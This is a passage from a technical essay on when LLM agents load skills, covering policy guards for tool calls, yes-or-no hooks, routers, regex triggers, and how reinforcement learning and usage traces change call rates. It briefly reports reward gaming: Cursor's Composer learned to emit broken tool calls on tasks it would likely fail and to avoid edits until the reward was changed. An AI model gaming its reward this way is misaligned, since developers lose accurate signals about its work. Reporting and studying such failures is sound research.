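A developer could try to settle the ambiguity once by writing the trigger condition in code. The closest evidence comes from customer-service agents, which must follow written company policies.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to translate the airline and retail policies in Tau²-Bench into rules that allow or block each tool call, sampling five translations of each policy. Of the candidate rules, 37% of the 79 for the airline and 13% of the 53 for retail had structural defects. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate users first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two used for authentication. Software found such defects by comparing the rules with the list of tools.

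The researchers couldn't use that comparison to find rules that ran properly but had the wrong meaning. Under a telephone company's policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. When the researchers applied this rule to recorded sessions in which the agent had succeeded, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

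After the repairs, the airline and retail rules prevented most violations of the measured clauses. Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. An imperfect translation can therefore be very useful if someone tests it first.

Other translations range from nearly perfect to poor. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the same airline policy into 16 rules that gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. In AgentSpec, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues cite, model-written rules for agents in physical environments were right 96% of the time when they applied (precision), but they caught only 71% of the cases they should have (recall).

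Enforcement is harder in open-ended work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with an error rate below 10% when models translated the meaning of instructions in open-ended domains. The translations usually had correct syntax, which can hide errors in meaning. Even in mathematics, where language is unusually precise, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that 87.2% of one agent's formal statements compiled but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning.

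Some of these failures come from the model and others from the text. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine model-written formalisations of ten provisions of EU law and generated cases where the formalisations gave different results. Some matched real controversies among legal commentators, so there may be no single correct translation for a model to find. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly notes that when a rule translated from a company policy fails validation, the cause may be a bad translation or an ambiguous policy.

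Human review helps, but it takes work. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), one set of automatic checks flagged 73 of 714 sentences for review and caught 24 of 31 errors, so a reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would have missed seven. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), people corrected 45 rules drafted by a model, and these covered only the parts of the policies that software could enforce at a tool call. Few skill authors would put that much effort into the trigger of one skill.

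### Rules that depend on the conversation

Rules that depend on what people have said are also hard to enforce in code. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two-thirds of the airline policy's requirements are procedural, such as getting the user's explicit confirmation or offering insurance before booking. The arguments of a tool call don't record whether these steps happened.

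They compared two guards that check each call before it changes a booking. ToolGuard is a program that sees the call's arguments. PolicyGuard is a language model that also reads the conversation. The table shows the share of 50 tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four trials:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
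| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard hurt two of the three agents because it blocked too many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard, the other approach, had to read the conversation to work. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard, the agent completed none of the 104 trials that required a change. That result is clear, although the differences for individual agents are uncertain with only 50 tasks. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it made sessions take 74% longer.

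Relevance often depends on the conversation too. If a user writes "same as last month", only the earlier messages show whether the job calls for the invoicing skill. A guard that reads those messages can judge this better than a keyword rule, but it still relies on a model to interpret ordinary language.

These guards also don't detect when the model fails to call a skill, because each one checks a call that the model has already written. A developer could get round this by making a later action depend on the skill, for example by blocking edits to PDF files until the model has opened the PDF skill. An attempt to edit without it would then produce an error message, and the model could respond by loading the skill. But the developer has to know which later action shows that the skill was needed.

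### File patterns and typed commands

One of two simpler triggers in Claude Code is a file pattern, such as all files ending in `.pdf`. If a skill's author lists one, Anthropic says that Claude loads the skill automatically only when working with matching files. A file pattern is easy to check, but it doesn't capture what the user wants to do. It would keep the PDF skill from loading automatically during a discussion of a form that doesn't exist yet, and it would match whether the user wanted to correct a typo or rebuild the whole form. Anthropic also describes the setting only as a limit on when Claude can load the skill, so a match doesn't guarantee that it will.

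Typing a skill's name as a command guarantees that it loads, but the user has to notice when the skill applies. Anthropic recommends commands for actions with side effects, such as deploying an application, since Claude shouldn't deploy one just because the code looks ready. If the skill's author allows it to be loaded only by command, Claude Code also leaves its description out of the prompt. Commands work poorly for background knowledge, such as notes on how an old system works, because the user may not know the notes exist.

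### Making the model answer yes or no

A harness can require the model to judge whether each skill is relevant, without making the judgement for it. Spence did this in *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals* with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session. Each time the user sends a message, the hook adds an instruction to the prompt that tells Claude to write YES or NO with a reason for every skill, load the ones marked YES, and only then start work.

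Spence compared this with several alternatives, including a router, a separate program that chooses the skills. In this router, a smaller model reads the user's message and picks the skills, and a hook tells Claude to load them. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, four skills for the web framework Svelte, and 22 prompts that each matched one skill. The table shows how many prompts led Claude to load the right one:

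| Set-up | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No hook | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| One-line reminder to use skills | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Yes-or-no hook | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Router | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Instructions like the yes-or-no hook's, in Claude Code's built-in prompt hook | 12 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

Without a hook, Claude nearly always loaded a skill when the prompt contained a distinctive term such as `$state`, but it often failed to load the skill for more general questions about the same subject. The yes-or-no hook, which made Claude go through the list of skills, fixed those misses without changing any description, so ambiguous descriptions don't explain them. The last row is harder to explain, because similar instructions had no benefit when they reached Claude by a different route. Spence guesses that Claude gives less weight to instructions delivered that way.

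The tests are small. A hook that worked 87% of the time would still get 22 out of 22 about one time in twenty, and the second run reused the same prompts. Spence also stopped each trial after 20 seconds and allowed Claude to use only the tool that loads skills, whereas in ordinary work a coding agent can begin by reading or editing a file.

The perfect scores may also reflect a change in the model or the set-up rather than better hooks. In an earlier test, the yes-or-no hook reached 84% and the router 80%, but Spence used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and simulated Claude Code through Anthropic's programming interface. The success rate without a hook also rose between the tests, from almost zero to about half. Spence credits the stronger model and expects the rate to keep climbing, but the later and stronger Claude Opus 4.8 loaded no skills in the smart-contract audits.

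Spence then tried the two successful methods on 24 harder prompts, five of which needed no skill:

| Prompts | Yes-or-no hook | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a skill | 13 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Needed no skill | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Spence recommends the yes-or-no hook because it caused no needless calls. Its lead comes entirely from the five prompts that needed no skill, and the router did slightly better on the rest. Five prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but most everyday requests have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a router that so often recommends one anyway would be a nuisance.

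The hook also raised the average response time from 8.7 to 10.7 seconds with four skills. With the 83 skills in the smart-contract study, Claude would have to write 83 verdicts after every message.

### Could the harness choose instead?

Spence's router is close to what vidarh suggested in reply to the Hacker News comment. If the harness inserts the chosen skill's text into the prompt, the main model can't fail to call it. So vidarh is right that an unreliable main model doesn't prevent skills from being loaded. But the router still has to select the relevant skills, and Spence's sometimes recommended ones that didn't exist.

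One advantage of moving the choice to a router is that it can read the full text of every skill in advance, which made the search programs in the *SkillRouter* study much more accurate. The developer can also test the router separately and set its threshold according to whether a missed skill or an unnecessary one does more harm.

A router's main disadvantage is that it usually selects skills before work begins. In the smart-contract audits, for instance, the user's first message might not have shown which skills GPT-5.5 would need later.

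*ReSkill* avoids this problem by checking its triggers at every step. A trigger can fire at every step, only at the start, or whenever the agent's last action matches a regular expression. For example, the pattern `search\[.*\]` matches any search, so a skill with this trigger can give advice on reading the results just after they arrive. Each skill has a short note on when to follow it. Once a trigger puts the skill in the prompt, the model reads the note and judges whether the advice applies.

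A separate language model writes these patterns, and the software tests them on stored episodes before using them. It rejects any new pattern that would have fired in fewer than half of the episodes. This prevents skills that never load, but it doesn't check whether a pattern fires at the right time. If only 5% of tasks needed a skill, the software would reject a pattern that fired on exactly those tasks but accept one that matched every action.

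The test is reasonable for ALFWorld, where the agent has about 14 kinds of command and the same situations recur. In a library for general office work, the same test would reject most specialised skills.

The method also gives the model less control over when skills load. Some models followed a skill's advice where it didn't apply, and smaller ones sometimes wrote a skill's name as if it were a command in the game. *ReSkill* suggests explicit tool calls as an alternative, but then the model could fail to make them.

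### Can training do without a trigger?

Training can teach a model when to use a skill even if the skill's wording is ambiguous. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward makes a model more likely to call a skill wherever calling it raises the success rate, so nobody has to define relevance. A model could learn this way that a skill described as "Handles supplier invoices" also covers scanned receipts, although nobody wrote that down.

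Rewarding outcomes can teach a model to make a call only if the outcome depends on that call. An airline agent can change a booking correctly without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires. A reward that checks only the final booking gives full reward whether or not the agent asked for confirmation, so it can't teach the agent to ask. For this reason, *LEANGUARD* measures policy compliance separately from task completion. Skills that record a team's preferences have the same problem.

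Developers can sometimes get around this problem by checking the result instead of deciding whether the skill was relevant. For a formatting skill, a program can test whether a report has the required headings. Skills about tone or tact are harder to test, since they need a judge, and the developer would then face the kind of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. Rewarding the call itself wouldn't avoid the problem, because the developer would still have to decide which calls deserved the reward.

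Models also learn very little about precautions from outcome rewards. Suppose a skill requires the model to back up a database before changing its structure, and the change goes wrong once in 200 attempts. The backup raises the success rate by at most half a percentage point. Even without it, about 96% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no failure, so the model would learn nothing from them. In this case the developer can write an exact trigger, because commands that change a database's structure are easy to recognise. The harness can block any such command until the model has loaded the skill.

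## Do usage traces teach later models to call skills more often?

The Hacker News comment predicted that traces from people's current sessions will teach future models when to use skills. That can happen only if companies train on those sessions and the sessions contain enough good examples of deciding when to call a skill. Companies do train on some of them, but a model that rarely calls a skill produces few examples of calling it, so its traces may teach the next model to leave the skill unused too.

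### Learning from live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published detailed accounts of training models on live use. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor used reinforcement learning to teach the model when not to make a suggestion.

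In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so training mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected.

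Live use can therefore teach a model whether to act. But learning when to show a Tab suggestion is much easier than learning when to open a skill. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the user's reaction to each suggestion is simple to record. When a coding agent opens a skill, the effect may appear only at the end of a long job.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding model that calls tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor did not report how often the model called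 tools or skills, so these gains may have come from better code alone.

The training also unintentionally taught Composer to write broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so broken calls got no reward, positive or negative. Most valid attempts at these tasks got a negative reward, which made them less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

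Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until Cursor changed the reward. So even when training uses real sessions, a flaw in the data or the reward can change how often a model acts.

### Which sessions can companies use?

Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company can train on chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code, from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it doesn't train on business and API customers' Claude Code sessions unless the customer opts in.

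OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT and Codex sessions unless they opt out, and it excludes business and API customers by default (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*). A separate setting controls whether it can train on full Codex environments. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that from 29 November 2026, OpenAI will train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak Blue, its access level for cybersecurity specialists, even if the user has turned training off. After complaints, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out for these sessions.

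GitHub announced similar terms for its Copilot coding assistant in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Since 24 April 2026, it has used interactions from Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts for training unless the user opts out, but not from Business and Enterprise accounts. GitHub says training on Microsoft employees' sessions had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

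These companies can therefore train on many real coding sessions. But their terms don't show which sessions they use, or whether training on them affects skill use. All three companies also exclude business accounts from training by default, which leaves out some of the most relevant examples, because businesses have good reason to write skills about their own procedures.

Some traces may also be incomplete. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic does not train on raw content from connectors, including servers that use MCP, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. A training trace may therefore include a call to a company database but not the result that would show whether the call was useful.

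### How a low call rate persists

Suppose a developer collects traces, keeps only the successful ones, trains the next model to imitate them, and then repeats the process with traces from the new model. Let *p* be the chance that the model calls a relevant skill, *s*₁ the success rate with the call and *s*₀ the success rate without it. Among the traces that survive the filter, those with and without a call are in the ratio *ps*₁ to (1 − *p*)*s*₀. If the next model imitates them perfectly, then

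new odds of calling = old odds × (*s*₁ / *s*₀)

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If success is 75% with the call and 50% without it, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5:

| Rounds of training | Starting at 40% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 88% | 10% |
| 12 | 99% | 57% |

The skill is equally useful in both columns. A model that starts out calling it in 40% of sessions passes 60% by the third round, while one that starts at 1% needs twelve rounds to pass 50%. If each round is a model release and releases come every three months, twelve rounds take three years.

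A smaller benefit makes the process much slower. If calling the skill raises success from 50% to 57%, a model that starts out calling it 1% of the time takes 36 rounds to pass 50%. If the success rate is the same with and without the call, the call rate doesn't change, however many traces the developer collects.

Chance can also eliminate a rare call. With a call rate of 1% and 100 relevant sessions per round, there is a 47% chance that no trace contains both the call and a success. A model that perfectly imitated the remaining traces would stop calling the skill. In practice, examples of calling other skills might keep the model calling this one. Such transfer matters because Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections, and most of them probably appear in very few sessions.

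Keeping only successful traces doesn't remove those in which the model should have called a skill but didn't. The log can record that the skill was available, but a user who gets a working result has little reason to report that the skill would have improved it. The trace then counts as a success, and training on it teaches the next model to do the task without the skill.

Live sessions have one advantage over automated tests: users may react to things the tests don't measure. A team that wants reports in a certain format will probably correct a report in the wrong one, even if its facts are right. If the developer counts these corrections as failures, calls to the formatting skill will be more common among the successful traces. This could help teach later models to call skills that record preferences, as long as users make the corrections where the software can log them.

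Learning from these reactions takes a lot of data. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a user usually asks for a job once, so differences between jobs and users add noise to the comparison. Jackson and colleagues say that training on live use needs large batches for this reason, even when all the data comes from the current model.

### Adding the missing examples

When a user types a skill's name, the resulting trace shows the model working with the skill's instructions, an example the model might never have produced on its own. But fine-tuning normally trains only on the model's own text, and the user wrote the command that called the skill. Training on this trace therefore teaches the model to follow the skill but not to call it.

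A developer could convert the trace by removing the command from the user's message and adding a call written by the model. The trace would then show the model calling the skill on a job where a person thought it was relevant. Sessions in which the user gets a poor result and then asks for the skill are even more useful, because they show where the model should have called it but didn't.

Typed commands are a biased sample, though. People use them for skills they already know about, and some commands are for actions, such as deployment, that the model shouldn't start on its own. Converting those traces would teach the behaviour that requiring a command was meant to prevent. In addition, many skills have triggers other than typed commands. Of the 83 smart-contract skills that Gao and colleagues collected, 17 start from explicit user input or command arguments, 28 depend on features of the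 code under audit, and the rest either always apply or don't specify when to start.

Developers can get more representative examples by selecting sessions in which a skill seems relevant and having the harness load it in a random half. They would need about 60 sessions in each group to detect a difference between 75% and 50% success, and about 800 in each to detect a difference between 57% and 50%. If they instead relied on a model that calls the skill in 1% of relevant sessions, they would need about 6,000 of those sessions to observe 60 calls, and the sessions with calls would not be a random sample.

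The experiment can also shorten the twelve rounds to one. If half of the sessions load the skill, and success is again 75% with it and 50% without, then 60% of the successful traces will contain the skill. The developer can rewrite those that contain it to show the model making the call itself, then train the next model on all the successful traces. If the next model imitates them perfectly, the call rate would rise from 1% to 60%.

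However, on jobs where the skill makes no difference, half of the successful traces would still contain it, so the same procedure would teach the next model to call it needlessly on half of those jobs. A developer should therefore add the rewritten examples only for kinds of work where the skill helped in the experiment.

### Do newer models call skills more often?

If traces from use were steadily fixing the problem, newer models should call skills more often than older ones in the same harness. SkillsBench tested three Claude models in OpenHands, listed here from oldest to newest:

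| Model | Trials with a call | Solved, no skills installed | Solved, skills installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 33.5% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.3% | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.9% | 45.7% | 54.1% |

The rate of skill calls rose almost ten points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which fits the prediction. But Sonnet 4.6, the oldest of the three, called skills the most. It also solved the fewest tasks without them, so it may have needed more help. A greater need for help doesn't explain the rise between the two Opus models, because Opus 4.8 did slightly better without skills than Opus 4.7.

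More calls also didn't bring a larger benefit. Installing the skills raised Opus 4.7's score by about 11 points and Opus 4.8's by about 8. A rising invocation rate can therefore look like progress even when the skills are adding less.

In the smart-contract study, all the models that Gao and colleagues tested were released between 23 April and 29 May 2026, at least six months after Anthropic launched skills. Their developers had about the same time to gather traces, yet GPT-5.5 loaded skills in every audit and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released five weeks later, loaded none. Time alone can't explain that difference, but the companies may have collected different amounts of data or trained on it differently.

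### When older prompts cause too many calls

Anthropic's prompting advice also suggests that newer models respond differently to instructions about tools. The company's *Opus 4.5 Migration Guide*, a skill for moving projects to Claude Opus 4.5, lists tool overtriggering (calling tools too often) among the problems to fix. The newsletter article *Official Claude Prompting* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Opus 4.5 is more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. Prompts that developers wrote to keep models from calling tools too rarely may therefore now make them call tools too often.

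The remedy is milder wording. The copy of the migration skill on SkillsMP, a directory of skills, recommends changing "You MUST" to "You should" in tool instructions, but only if the user reports too many calls. *Claude prompting best practices*, a third-party summary, extends the warning to Opus 4.6.

This change doesn't mean that newer models have stopped missing calls. Suppose a relevant request gives the call a score 2 below that of an ordinary answer, and an irrelevant request gives it a score 6 below. A forceful instruction adds 3 to the call's score in an older model and 5 in a newer one that responds more strongly. These numbers are invented, but they give the following probabilities of a call:

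| Request | Either model, no instruction | Older model, with instruction | Newer model, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 12% | 73% | 95% |
| Irrelevant | 0.25% | 5% | 27% |

The newer model misses as many useful calls as the older one without the instruction, but makes far more needless calls with it. This could explain why Anthropic warned about overtriggering yet still recommended "pushy" skill descriptions in *Skill Creator*. The warning concerns forceful instructions in the system prompt, whereas a new skill may have only its description to prompt a call.

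The timing also makes skill traces an unlikely cause of the change. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, less than six weeks after it launched skills, which left little time to collect users' sessions with skills and train on them. Sessions with ordinary tools were already available and could have contributed, but a general improvement in following instructions would have had the same effect without any new traces.

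Model versions have continued to differ since then. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a separate guide for each recent model. Its list of differences for Claude Fable 5.1 includes when the model triggers a search at low effort, a setting that limits how much work the model does. The list for Fable 5.2 includes prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old prompt may therefore see the call rate change because the prompt no longer suits the model.

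Companies can also change the prompt and the model at the same time. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that much of Claude's context comes from the system prompt, skills, project files and memory. If a new release of a coding product calls skills more often, a user can't tell whether the cause is the model's training or the other text in its context.

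### Separating traces from other causes

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of usage traces on skill use. Between two releases, a company may add synthetic examples, change its reinforcement-learning tasks, train the model to follow instructions more closely and revise its harness. Any of these changes could make the model call skills more often.

Tests on models from late 2026 would at least extend the series. *Skill Roulette*, an experiment Lee and colleagues have planned, will use two such models. But they come from different companies, so the experiment can't measure change between generations unless someone repeats its trials on older or later models.

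To isolate the effect of traces, a company would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from product sessions. It could then compare how often each copy invokes skills in the same harness, using skills that didn't exist when the sessions were collected. It would also need to include requests for which no skill is useful, because otherwise a model that had learned to open every listed skill would get the best score.
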